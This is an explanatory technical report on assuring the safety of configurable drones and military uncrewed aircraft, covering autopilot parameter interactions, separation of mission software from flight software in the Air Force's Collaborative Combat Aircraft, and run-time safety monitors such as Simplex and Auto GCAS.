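Engineers know how to lift many software analyses, but lifting an argument is harder. A safety case might claim that the drone is safe because its designers dealt with each of five hazards. That reasoning fails for a variant whose radio introduces a sixth. Murphy and colleagues lift the structure of the argument and require proofs that its steps remain valid across the variants. They tried the method on part of an assurance case for one product line, which shows that it can work but not how much effort it saves on a full product. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) formalises the same approach for templates, reusable argument patterns that engineers fill in.

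A lifted argument covers only the choices in the maker's description of the product. If that description includes the laser scanner but not the minimum clearance, the analysis cannot find the conflict between the thermal camera and the 8 m setting.

### A setting that broke the law

A maker can also offer a setting it should not have offered. Tesla drivers with Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance feature, could choose among profiles that changed how the car drove. An October 2020 update let cars roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The "Average" and "Assertive" profiles allowed this, according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*.

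Tesla told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that the function required six conditions besides the driver's choice of profile (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, 2022). The car had to be approaching an all-way stop below 5.6 mph with good visibility, every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had to have detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022, then recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with a software update. It knew of no collisions or injuries related to the function.

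The software worked as Tesla had designed it, so testing it against its specification would have found no fault. But Claims Journal (2022) reported that the specification appeared to conflict with state laws requiring a complete stop. A complete stop also gives pedestrians some protection when the cameras miss them, while Tesla's conditions relied on the cameras detecting everyone at risk. The driver's consent couldn't justify the added risk to pedestrians, who had not agreed to the setting.

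Makers therefore need to test every option they offer users and show that it is legal and acceptably safe. This is manageable for a few driving profiles but much harder for an autopilot with hundreds of adjustable parameters.

### Autopilot settings that are dangerous together

ArduPilot and PX4 are widely used open-source autopilots for drones. Their developers publish a recommended range for most settings, and users can change many of them during flight. ArduPilot had 247 adjustable control settings when researchers at Purdue University and NEC Laboratories America tested both programs in 2019.

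In *RVFUZZER*, Kim, Kim and colleagues used fuzz testing, an automated method that tries many inputs in search of failures. Their tool flew a simulated drone, changed a setting and measured how far the drone strayed from the state that the autopilot was trying to hold. If the average error over a short period exceeded a threshold, the tool recorded a failure. It found 89 faults. In 63 cases, the autopilot accepted dangerous values outside the published range. In the other 26, the published range itself included dangerous values.

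The tool first varied one setting with the others at their defaults, then repeated the test with other settings at their extremes. One PX4 setting limits how fast the drone can tilt its nose up or down. Dangerous values made up 0.4% of the setting's published range in the first test and 88.1% in the second. In earlier tests cited in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025), a pitch rate of 221 degrees per second could crash the drone when two related settings were high. The default limit is 220, and the published range extends to 1,800.

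In *Exploration of Failures in an sUAS Controller Software Product Line*, Purandare and Cohen (2024) tested such interactions among 50 PX4 settings. Each setting could take its default, minimum or maximum value, or a value halfway between the default and either limit. They simulated an eight-waypoint mission for all 200 single changes from the defaults and all 19,600 pairs of changes. The mission failed for about 15% of the single changes and almost 40% of the pairs.

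Some pairs of changes fail even though each change is safe alone. If 15% of values are dangerous alone, about 28% of pairs contain at least one of them. The remaining failures, more than a tenth of all pairs, must come from combining two safe changes. Purandare and Cohen also tested every combination of three values for each of eight important settings, using only values that had not failed alone. Of these 6,561 combinations, 48.7% failed. In one case, three individually safe changes made the drone crash soon after takeoff, but adding two more changes let it complete the mission, though unsteadily.

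These percentages are probably much higher than the failure rate among real users, who tend to make smaller changes, and the tests used a simulator. But the tests show that a maker cannot justify a range by testing one setting at a time, even at every value.

### Why the safe values depend on each other

The mathematics of flight control helps to explain these interactions. Many autopilots correct an error in position or angle using three adjustable numbers, called gains. The proportional gain, k_p, determines the response to the present error. The integral gain, k_i, determines the response to the error accumulated over time, and the derivative gain, k_d, the response to how fast the error is changing. In the simplified model used by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RouthSearch*, positive gains keep the drone stable only if

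(k_p + a₁)(k_d + a₂) > k_i

where a₁ and a₂ describe the aircraft and are positive in this example. Suppose both equal 1 and all three gains start at 1. The left side is 4, so the drone is stable. If a user raises k_i to 3, it remains stable, because 4 is greater than 3. If the user instead lowers k_p to 0.25, the left side falls to 2.5, which is still greater than the original k_i of 1. But if the user makes both changes, 2.5 is less than 3 and the drone becomes unstable. No pair of separate ranges that allows both changes can prevent this.

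Because real drones do not follow the simplified model exactly, Wang and colleagues used the formula as a starting point and adjusted the boundary with simulated flights in eight flight modes of ArduPilot and PX4. On average, 92.0% of the settings that their method marked as dangerous were dangerous, but it missed 15.3% of the dangerous ones. The method is therefore useful for finding faults, but a manufacturer that relied on it to block dangerous settings would still let many through.

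Which settings were safe also depended on the flight mode. When a drone returns home, ArduPilot waits until it is close enough to its landing point before starting the descent. In one simulation, with three gains set within ArduPilot's published ranges, the drone kept circling without getting close enough, so it never landed. A survey drone that passed all its tests while flying along power lines could therefore still fail when told to return home.

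Weather can also shrink the range of safe values. For ArduPilot's maximum tilt angle, Kim and colleagues found no dangerous values within the range in calm air. In strong simulated wind, such as 10 m/s horizontally, 13% of the range became dangerous because the drone could not tilt far enough at those settings to resist the gusts.

### How much choice safety costs

Makers can remove dangerous combinations of settings by narrowing the recommended ranges, but this also removes safe ones. In *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2021) measured this trade-off for 20 ArduPilot settings. They trained a model on flight records to predict how a drone would respond, then used it to search for dangerous combinations within the recommended ranges. The search flagged 2,319 combinations, and simulations confirmed that 2,036 were dangerous. They also tested 106 of them on real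 drones, which strayed off course or crashed.

They then calculated sets of narrower ranges. The table shows three examples and how many of the flagged combinations each would still allow.

| Ranges | Harmless combinations allowed | Dangerous combinations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 27 | 1 |
| Intermediate | 62 | 29 |
| Wide | 103 | 133 |

The narrow ranges block all but one of the 2,036 dangerous combinations, but they also block 256 of the 283 that turned out to be harmless. The tool specifically searched for dangerous combinations, so the table does not show what proportion of all possible settings is dangerous.

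Of the combinations confirmed in 2021, ArduPilot would reject 564 before takeoff but accept them during flight. An autopilot can fix this more simply, by running the same check at both times or by preventing users from changing such settings in the air.

*RisConFix* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent proposal for repairing bad settings during flight. A program detects abnormal flight and gets better values from a large language model. In simulations of 1,421 risky configurations, the better of two models repaired 97%, usually at the first attempt, and the other repaired 82%. But the program treats a drone as off course only after it has been more than 10 m from its path for more than ten readings in a row. A survey drone 8 m from a live wire could hit it before the repair began. The repair also creates a configuration that nobody has approved, so a certified drone would need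 an independent way to reject a bad one, such as a trusted monitor.

### Approving settings jointly

For some settings, the maker can replace separate ranges with a rule that links the settings. Suppose the survey drone normally keeps 15 m from live wires and flies at up to 5 m/s. If a fault turns it towards a wire, it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s². It needs v/2 + v²/6 metres to stop from speed v, by the formula used earlier for the drone's boundary. The power company wants to reduce the clearance to 8 m and raise the speed to 8 m/s.

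| Clearance | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 5 m/s | 6.7 m | Stops in time |
| 8 m | 5 m/s | 6.7 m | Stops in time |
| 15 m | 8 m/s | 14.7 m | Barely stops in time |
| 8 m | 8 m/s | 14.7 m | Hits the wire |

With separate ranges for speed and clearance, the maker would have to cap every customer's speed at about 5.5 m/s to keep flight at 8 m clearance safe. The cap would also apply to customers who stay 15 m away, although they could safely fly at about 8.1 m/s. With a joint rule, the drone calculates the maximum safe speed from the clearance each customer chooses. The regulator would assess the rule and the software that enforces it, rather than a list of approved numbers.

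The rule must account for everything that affects safety. If a heavier camera reduces the braking to 2 m/s², the drone needs 8.75 m to stop from 5 m/s, so it would hit the wire with a combination of settings that was safe before. Wind and errors in the measured position would require a further margin. Engineers can derive such a rule for three or four well-understood quantities and test it near its limits, but they probably cannot do this for 50 autopilot settings whose interactions nobody has fully described.

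The maker can then offer fewer choices. It could lock the flight-control gains and sell a few tested bundles of settings, such as "close inspection" at 8 m and 5 m/s with the laser scanner, and "fast survey" at 15 m and 7 m/s. It would test each bundle as a whole, including return to home and flight in strong wind. Customers would lose some freedom to tune the autopilot, but most power companies only want to inspect lines. The army would still want to install its own route planner, which is new code that no range of settings can cover.

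## Can mission software be replaced without recertifying the vehicle?

The army can install its own route planner without anyone reassessing the whole survey drone, provided the planner can affect the flight only through commands that the flight software checks. The maker has to design the drone this way from the start and show that the planner cannot bypass those checks. The US Air Force is building combat drones this way, and in February 2026 one of them changed its mission software in mid-air.

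### How to separate two programs

Suppose the route planner and the code that keeps the drone level run on the same computer. The maker first partitions the memory. The operating system gives each program its own area, and the processor blocks any attempt to write outside it. A faulty planner can then corrupt its own map but not the flight code's measurement of the drone's tilt.

The maker partitions time as well. The computer might repeat a 20-millisecond cycle in which the flight code runs for 8 ms, the radio software for 2 ms and the planner for 10 ms. If the planner needs 15 ms to work out a route, the operating system interrupts it after 10 ms and lets it finish in the next cycle, so the flight code still runs 50 times a second. Time is harder to divide on a processor with several cores because the cores share access to memory, so a planner that reads a large terrain map on one core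 can slow down the flight code on another.

Next, the maker defines an interface, the set of messages that may pass between the programs. The planner might send waypoints, each with a position, height and speed, and receive the drone's location and battery charge. The definition must specify what each number means as well as its format. If the planner gives heights above the ground and the flight software reads them as heights above the takeoff point, a drone that takes off in a valley could fly into a hillside.

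The flight software then checks every command that crosses the interface. It would reject a waypoint outside the boundary, a height above 120 m, a speed too high for the chosen clearance from live wires, or a damaged or late message. If no valid commands arrive, the vehicle might hover for ten seconds, then return home. *Development and Implementation of a Mission Data-Handling Algorithm* describes an automatic flight guidance system with a similar "safety gateway" and procedures for timeouts and rejected messages.

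Finally, the maker has to argue that the mission software can't affect the flight software in any other way. The programs may share a battery, a cooling fan and a satellite receiver, and a fault could spread through any of them. No test can show that the engineers have thought of everything the programs share. The power company's new planner makes tighter turns, which drain the battery faster even though all the planner's messages are valid. The flight software therefore needs to keep a reserve of charge that no planner can use, perhaps by forcing a return when the charge falls to 30%.

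### Certifying the parts

Airliner makers developed much of this method to reduce the number of computers on an aircraft. Older aircraft had a separate computer for each function, which isolated faults but required many units. In integrated modular avionics, several functions share a computer. The Boeing 787's central system eliminated more than 100 separate units, according to Schrage's 2023 presentation *Open IMA*.

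The industry standard ARINC 653 defines how programs use a partitioned operating system. Another standard, DO-297, divides the work among the computer supplier, the program suppliers and an integrator who combines their products. The integrator also keeps the tables that allot memory and time, so giving a new planner 12 ms instead of 10 would change the integrator's data.

Regulators can approve some parts separately. In June 2019, EASA issued its first authorisation for an integrated modular avionics module, to the French company Thales. Schrage explains that an aircraft maker that installs the module can count the authorisation towards a type certificate. This reduces the remaining work, but the maker still has to show that the parts are safe together on that aircraft.

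In a 2002 report for NASA, John Rushby, a computer scientist at the American research institute SRI International, examined what separate approvals would have to prove. His method relies on assume-guarantee contracts, which specify how each part must behave if its stated assumptions hold. The survey drone's contract might look like this.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Route planner | It receives the drone's position ten times a second, accurate to 2 m | It sends at most five waypoints a second, all inside the boundary |
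| Flight software | It receives at most five waypoints a second, all inside the boundary | It sends the drone's position ten times a second, accurate to 2 m |

Each part's guarantee depends on the other's, so Rushby avoided circular reasoning by dividing time into steps. Engineers prove that each part meets its guarantee at any step if the other has met its own at every earlier step. Neither part can then be the first to fail. If the first failure came at step 500, both parts would have met their guarantees through step 499 and so, by the proof, would also meet them at step 500. Engineers who replace the planner need to check only that the new one meets the same contract.

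But a faulty planner may not meet its guarantees, so Rushby also required guarantees for abnormal conditions, for which partitioning is essential. The flight software must keep the drone under control whatever the planner sends.

If the maker wants to keep its flight approval through any change of planner, this guarantee has to hold for every planner anyone might write. Safe flights with two or three planners cannot establish that. The maker could test the flight software with random and hostile commands, much as researchers did with autopilot settings, and prove the most important limits mathematically. The earlier proof that the drone stops 5 m short of its boundary works for any planner, because it depends only on the drone's speed, reaction time and braking.

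### The Air Force separates the pilot from the aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly beside crewed fighters and take directions from their pilots. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A, and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A. The production versions drop the Y, which marks a prototype.

Each aircraft has two layers of software, which the Air Force calls flight autonomy (the flight-critical layer) and mission autonomy (the mission software). Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit learning to operate the aircraft, described mission autonomy as "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*.

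The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard, defines the boundary between the layers. Software companies write mission autonomy with a shared development kit. Aircraft makers are responsible for integrating the mission autonomy with the flight software, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

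The US Air Force made A-GRA public in July 2026, together with a companion standard for sensors and other mission equipment. Its announcement, *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, says the two standards allow rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". Its earlier slides, *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), said only that A-GRA "minimizes" the impact. Under the older wording, someone still has to assess how much each update affects the aircraft.

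Following a standard is not evidence of safety either. The UK Ministry of Defence's *PYRAMID Technical Standard Guidance* (2025), which covers a comparable architecture for military aircraft, makes users responsible for the safety of anything they build with the architecture.

A shared interface can save much integration work. Connecting six mission programs to ten types of aircraft would take 60 separate designs without one, but 16 pieces of work with one, because each program and each aircraft has to meet the standard only once. Engineers would still want to test the combinations they plan to fly. The Air Force promises on its page for the standard, *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, that users can move software between aircraft "in hours rather than months". In early 2026, Ben Bradley of Shield AI, which makes a mission program called Hivemind, said integrating it with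 a new type of aircraft takes weeks.

### What the 2026 flights demonstrated

In early February 2026, a YFQ-42A flew with Sidekick, a mission program from Collins Aerospace, and followed a ground operator's commands for more than four hours. On 24 February, a YFQ-44A flew to a designated point and switched on Hivemind, which completed a series of test tasks. The aircraft then switched to Anduril's own program, Lattice, which repeated the tasks before landing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. General Atomics had made a similar switch on an older drone in 2025, as it noted in *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*.

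The February switch showed that programs from two companies can control the same aircraft on the same flight, but not that a unit could load an unfamiliar program and take off. Both programs were presumably on board before takeoff, and engineers had probably tested each with the aircraft. The tasks may also have been simple, since Jensen compared the early tests to those for a student pilot, who must first learn to stay in an assigned space and avoid other aircraft.

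The Air Force and the companies have described what the aircraft did, but not which safety reviews each program went through or how long they took. Without those facts, outsiders cannot judge whether the software change affected airworthiness.

Later flights were more demanding. In October, an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). In November, Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). A YFQ-42A then fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Because the target was digital,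 the shot tested the aircraft's ability to launch a missile more than its software's ability to recognise a real enemy.

The CCAs' first large exercise, Emerald Flag, has not yet produced public results. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported on 3 December that two aircraft of each type had flown about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for it. The aircraft are due to join crewed fighters in a practice attack. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the experimental unit expects to learn whether the radios and controls work and whether pilots come to trust the drones.

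The US Air Force ordered both types of aircraft into production in 2026 and gave six companies contracts to compete to supply mission software, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Three of the companies, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, received funding for the first six-month round. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its pilots' needs, which gives suppliers a reason to keep updating it.

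| | Demonstrated by early December 2026 | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of supplier | Programs from three companies flew on the prototypes | The Air Force will choose a main supplier by summer 2027 and can still buy from the other five |
| Replacing software | One aircraft switched between two programs in flight | Users will move programs between types of aircraft in hours |
| Airworthiness | Prototypes flew test flights with different programs | Updates to mission software will leave airworthiness unaffected |
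| Combat | A YFQ-42A fired a missile at a digital target | The Air Force will have more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade |

### A crash caused by the flight software

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. After a safety review with the Air Force, its maker, General Atomics, attributed the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft" (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026).

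The autopilot is part of the flight software, which is separate from the mission programs, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains. The crash therefore does not suggest that a mission program interfered with the flight software. But quick mission updates depend on flight software that engineers have already shown to be safe, and this aircraft's flight software was new.

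General Atomics' standard autopilot has flown 9.3 million hours on aircraft that do not make violent manoeuvres, according to David Alexander, the president of its aircraft business, in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). The YFQ-42A needed a different autopilot for sharp turns, which had flown only about 43 times. Even 43 flights without a failure would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about one flight in 14.

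The new autopilot limits commands to protect the aircraft, and it has to adjust the limits with speed because the same movement of a control surface produces roughly four times the force at twice the speed. The limits also depend on weight and balance. The same force turns a light aircraft more sharply than a heavy one, and an aircraft becomes less stable as its centre of gravity moves back. An autopilot with the wrong values for speed, weight or centre of gravity could respond dangerously to a reasonable command.

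The company has not said publicly whether the formula was wrong or the autopilot used the wrong data, and no accident board report appears to have come out by early December. Defense One (2026) reported that technical authorities had to endorse the corrected software before the aircraft flew again, about six weeks after the crash.

Fitting a different sensor or weapon to a configurable aircraft changes its weight and balance, so the flight software needs correct data for every load. Mission software can also change the weight and balance by firing a weapon. An AIM-120 weighs about 160 kg, and the autopilot must adjust to the lighter aircraft at once. The maker's argument about what crosses the boundary between mission and flight software must therefore cover weapon release.

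### What a sound interface leaves open

Even perfect separation does not show that a new mission program makes good decisions. The army's planner could send the survey drone back and forth over a school playground, and the flight software would accept every waypoint as long as the drone stayed inside its boundary and below 120 m.

The drone might still be airworthy under the civil definition if its approved design permits any planner that meets the contract, but under the British military definition an assessor would have to consider the playground.

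If mission software is treated like a pilot, it can be replaced without recertifying the vehicle, just as an aircraft keeps its certificate when its crew changes. The new software would still need its own approval, as a new pilot needs a licence, and the finding of "safe to operate itself safely" that Spayne and colleagues propose could serve as that approval. Assessors could do much of the work in simulation, without reassessing the evidence about the airframe.

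Checks on single commands can also miss damage that accumulates. Suppose engineers have tested the drone's frame for 10,000 hard turns. With a planner that makes two hard turns per flight, the frame should last 5,000 flights. A planner that makes 20 per flight would reach 10,000 turns in 500 flights, even though every turn is within the limits. The contract would need to restrict the total, or the flight software would have to count the turns and flag the drone for inspection.

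Timing can also cause problems. Partitioning guarantees a program a share of the computer's time, but that share may be too small. If a new planner needs 200 ms of computing to find a route and gets 10 ms in each 20 ms cycle, it takes 0.4 seconds to finish. A drone flying at 12 m/s travels almost 5 m in that time, so the route may begin at a point it has already passed. A new program can also overload the person in charge. A fighter pilot who can answer one question a minute from a CCA while flying their own aircraft may not be able to answer five a minute.

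Some functions are hard to classify as either mission or flight software. Jensen's basic tests for the AI pilot include avoiding other aircraft. If only the mission software does this, replacing it changes the risk to everyone flying nearby. Designers could put collision avoidance in the flight software instead, or add a run-time monitor that overrides the mission software when another aircraft comes too close. The survey drone's obstacle-avoidance module presents the same choice. If nothing else stops the drone from hitting a pylon, the module is flight-critical, and customers should not be free to replace it.

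Weapons are harder still, because flight software cannot determine whether a target is hostile. It could keep the weapons bay closed outside a permitted area or until a person authorises the shot. But if the mission software misidentified a friendly jet as an enemy, it would still send a correctly formatted request to fire, and a pilot who trusted the software might approve it. An update that does not affect airworthiness may therefore still need new weapons tests under the Pentagon's rules.

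### Why civil customers rarely swap mission software

Civil makers have much of the same technology. Airliners use partitioned computers, and *Specification of Integrated and Modular Architecture for Drones* (2021), from the European research project COMP4DRONES, lists flight control and mission management as separate parts. The drone maker Parrot provides tools for developers to build their own missions, including guidance modes written in C++ or Python (*mission.yaml file format*). A power company could use such tools to write a flight pattern for branching power lines.

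Owners of certified civil aircraft replace the mission software with another company's much less often, probably partly because of questions about responsibility. In the United States, a company seeking a supplemental type certificate for its add-on may need details of the maker's software, and the maker has little reason to help a competitor. If the aircraft crashed, the two companies could also spend years arguing over whose software was at fault, much as Airbus and its engine suppliers disagreed about the A400M.

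The Air Force can overcome these obstacles because it buys the aircraft, owns the interface standard and decides for itself whether the aircraft are airworthy. It requires every supplier to comply with A-GRA and intends to field about 1,000 CCAs, so companies that want the business have to cooperate. A power company with 30 drones has no such influence. It also has less to gain, since it faces no adversary that changes tactics and the maker's updates usually arrive soon enough.

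Civil customers could have more choice of route planners if a maker asked its regulator to assess the flight software and its checks as one fixed part, then published the contract for planners. The power company could buy any planner that met the contract. But the company would still need evidence about the planner's routes for flights near villages, unless the flight software could keep the drone away from houses whatever route the planner sent.

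## Can a safety monitor make up for a controller that nobody can fully verify?

Checking every waypoint protects the survey drone only if the flight software that follows the waypoints is sound. Suppose the maker wants to replace part of that software with a neural network that holds the drone steadier in the gusts around pylons. The maker could not fully verify the network, but it could add a small monitor that takes control from the network when the drone gets too close to danger. Engineers call this run-time assurance. It can make up for incomplete verification, but only against dangers that the monitor can measure and the drone can escape. The monitor also needs correct figures for its drone.

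### A simple controller behind a complex one

Sorting names is a simple example of the principle. A fast new program produces a list, and a short checker checks that the names are in order, with none added or missing. If the list fails, an old, slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the names again, so the final list is always right even when the new program makes mistakes.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, applied the principle to control systems in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His design combines a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple, verified controller, and a switch between them. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, explains that the combined system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the high-performance one. Engineers call the design the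 Simplex architecture. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to a 1998 paper by Sha and others.

Unlike a list of names, a flight can't be redone after the drone hits a pylon, so the monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent the crash.

The American standards organisation ASTM has written a standard for such systems on drones, F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It describes four trusted parts. An input manager checks the sensor data, and a safety monitor uses the data to select which controller should fly. A recovery function keeps the drone safe, for example by braking and then hovering. A switch passes on commands from either the network or the recovery function, never both.

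The designer sets an outer limit that the drone must not cross, such as the edge of its permitted area, and an inner threshold at which the monitor takes control. The gap between them must leave room for the recovery manoeuvre. The monitor can hand control back once the drone is safe, but if it did so at the same threshold, control might pass back and forth several times a second. The designer could, for example, have the monitor take control 26 m from the edge and hand it back at 40 m.

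The standard also allows the maker to rely on the system only in conditions where the monitor can detect danger and the recovery function can deal with it. If the monitor works in winds up to 15 m/s but the drone can hover safely only in winds up to 12 m/s, the maker may rely on the system only in winds up to 12 m/s.

Even with a monitor, the trusted parts of the system must reach the development assurance level that the controller's job requires, according to Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard. If a failure of the controller could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery function all need level A. The maker still benefits, because these parts are much smaller than the network and can stay the same when it changes. One aim of the 2021 edition is to let makers upgrade the unverified part after certification with few changes to the approval. But ASTM warns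 designers not to use a monitor as a substitute for a well-designed controller.

### How much testing a monitor can save

Suppose the network wrongly steers the drone towards the edge of its area once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to stop one in 1,000 of these errors. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the drone crosses the edge once in a million hours. Demonstrating that rate directly at 95% confidence would take about three million hours of flight without a crossing. Demonstrating the two rates separately, each at 95% confidence, would take about 3,000 hours of flight without a network error and 3,000 successful interventions by the monitor. The maker could stage most of the interventions in simulation.

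The monitor's benefit depends heavily on whether its failures are independent of the network's errors. If 1% of the network's errors come from bad position data that also makes the monitor fail, the drone crosses the edge about 11 times in a million hours instead of once. Adding a second monitor that uses the same position data would hardly help.

A change to the network can also make the drone less safe without affecting the monitor. If a new version makes ten times as many errors, the drone will cross the edge ten times as often. The maker therefore needs to count interventions after each update, which takes far less flying than counting crashes because interventions are much more common.

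### A monitor needs to know the drone's payload

Consider a faster version of the drone that approaches a virtual fence, meaning a boundary on its map, at 15 m/s. It reacts within 0.2 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s². By the same formula as before, it needs

vτ + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.2 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 3 + 22.5 = 25.5 m

to stop, where v is its speed, τ its reaction time and a its braking. The monitor must therefore step in at least 25.5 m from the fence. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. The 0.2 seconds might consist of 0.1 seconds waiting for a new position, 0.02 seconds for the monitor to decide and 0.08 seconds for the motors to respond.

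Now the power company fits a heavier camera, which reduces the drone's braking to 4 m/s². The stopping distance rises to 3 + 28.1, or about 31.1 m. If the monitor is still set for 5 m/s², it intervenes 25.5 m from the fence, and the drone crosses the fence at 6.7 m/s (24 km/h) and stops 5.6 m beyond it. The monitor's code is correct, but its braking figure is out of date, so the monitor itself depends on the configuration it is meant to guard against.

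The maker could assume the heaviest payload it allows, so that every monitor intervenes at 31.1 m. Customers with light cameras would then lose some usable space beside every fence. Alternatively, the drone could identify its payload, look up the tested braking figure and stay grounded if it doesn't recognise the payload. It could also measure its braking briefly after takeoff, which would catch a mislabelled payload but not a later tailwind. The wrong weight and balance calculation behind the YFQ-42A crash suggests that even makers of combat aircraft can get such figures wrong.

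Partitioning must also keep the network from delaying or corrupting the monitor.

### Braking gradually with a barrier function

A monitor that switches controllers does nothing until the drone is 25.5 m from the fence, then applies maximum braking. A control barrier function can limit the commands earlier and more gently.

Let x be the drone's state, which here consists of its distance d from the fence and its speed v towards it. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive when the drone has room to spare, zero at the limit of safety and negative beyond it. The safe set consists of all states for which h(x) ≥ 0. For the fence, the designer could use

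h(x) = d − vτ − v²/(2a)

which is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. At 45.5 m from the fence and 15 m/s, the drone has a margin of 20 m.

The drone must then obey the condition

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes over time. It is negative when the margin is shrinking. The designer also chooses α, a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero. A drone that starts inside the safe set and always obeys the condition never leaves the set, provided the model of the drone is correct.

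Suppose α(h) = γh, with γ set to 0.5 per second. A margin of 20 m may then shrink by at most 10 m each second. If u is the acceleration that the drone commands, with negative values for braking, the condition becomes

u ≤ (γh − v)/(τ + v/a)

The table gives the result for a drone flying at 15 m/s, at several distances from the fence. For simplicity, the formula treats the reaction time as extra stopping distance.

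| Distance from fence | Margin h | Permitted command |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 34.5 m | Accelerate at up to 0.7 m/s² |
| 55.5 m | 30 m | Hold speed or brake |
| 45.5 m | 20 m | Brake at 1.6 m/s² or more |
| 35.5 m | 10 m | Brake at 3.1 m/s² or more |
| 25.5 m | 0 m | Brake at 4.7 m/s² or more |

A safety filter compares the network's command with these limits and picks the nearest permitted command. When the drone is 45.5 m away, the filter leaves a command to brake at 2 m/s² unchanged, but it replaces a command to hold speed with braking at 1.6 m/s². A drone that the filter has already slowed will reach the fence at much less than 15 m/s.

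The designer must choose h so that the drone can always carry out at least one permitted command. The last row requires braking at 4.7 m/s², which is possible for a drone that can brake at 5 m/s² but not for one with the heavier camera.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) compares filters with switches. A filter can enforce several limits at once, while a switch usually handles one or a few and may intervene more than necessary. But a filter needs access to low-level commands. If a supplier's software exposes only waypoints, the guard must use those, which makes it more conservative and less able to enforce limits on speed or turning force. A buyer who wants interchangeable mission software therefore has to decide early at which command level the guard will operate.

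### Pulling fighter pilots away from the ground

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a monitor that protects against errors by human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. ASTM uses Auto GCAS as an example of run-time assurance in which the pilot is the unverified controller. A licensed pilot may still become disoriented or pass out in a hard turn.

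Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, 2024). Before the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered wide service, the US Air Force expected it to save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16, across a fleet of about 640 (DefenceTalk). By August 2020, it had already been credited with saving 10 pilots in nine aircraft, according to a sponsored Defense One article, *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020).

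Counting each save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, but nine saves are still strong evidence that a monitor can rescue an aircraft from its controller. The ground is unusually well suited to this kind of monitoring, though, because it does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and pulling up is nearly always safe. Auto GCAS also needs data on the aircraft's performance, since a heavily loaded jet cannot pull up as sharply as a light one.

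Engineers developed the system separately from the aircraft, so authorities had to certify it retroactively (AIAA). Developers can therefore add a monitor to a product that customers already own. The system's maker, Lockheed Martin, also brought it to the F-35 years before the originally planned date of about 2026 (Lockheed Martin, 2019).

### Changing an AI pilot overnight

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, went further and let AI programs fly a modified F-16, the X-62A. In early December 2022, engineers in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme loaded their software onto the aircraft and flew it several times over a few days (DARPA, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). Defense One reported that the programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023.

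Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place. That averages almost 5,000 lines per flight. Engineers sometimes updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning (Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*).

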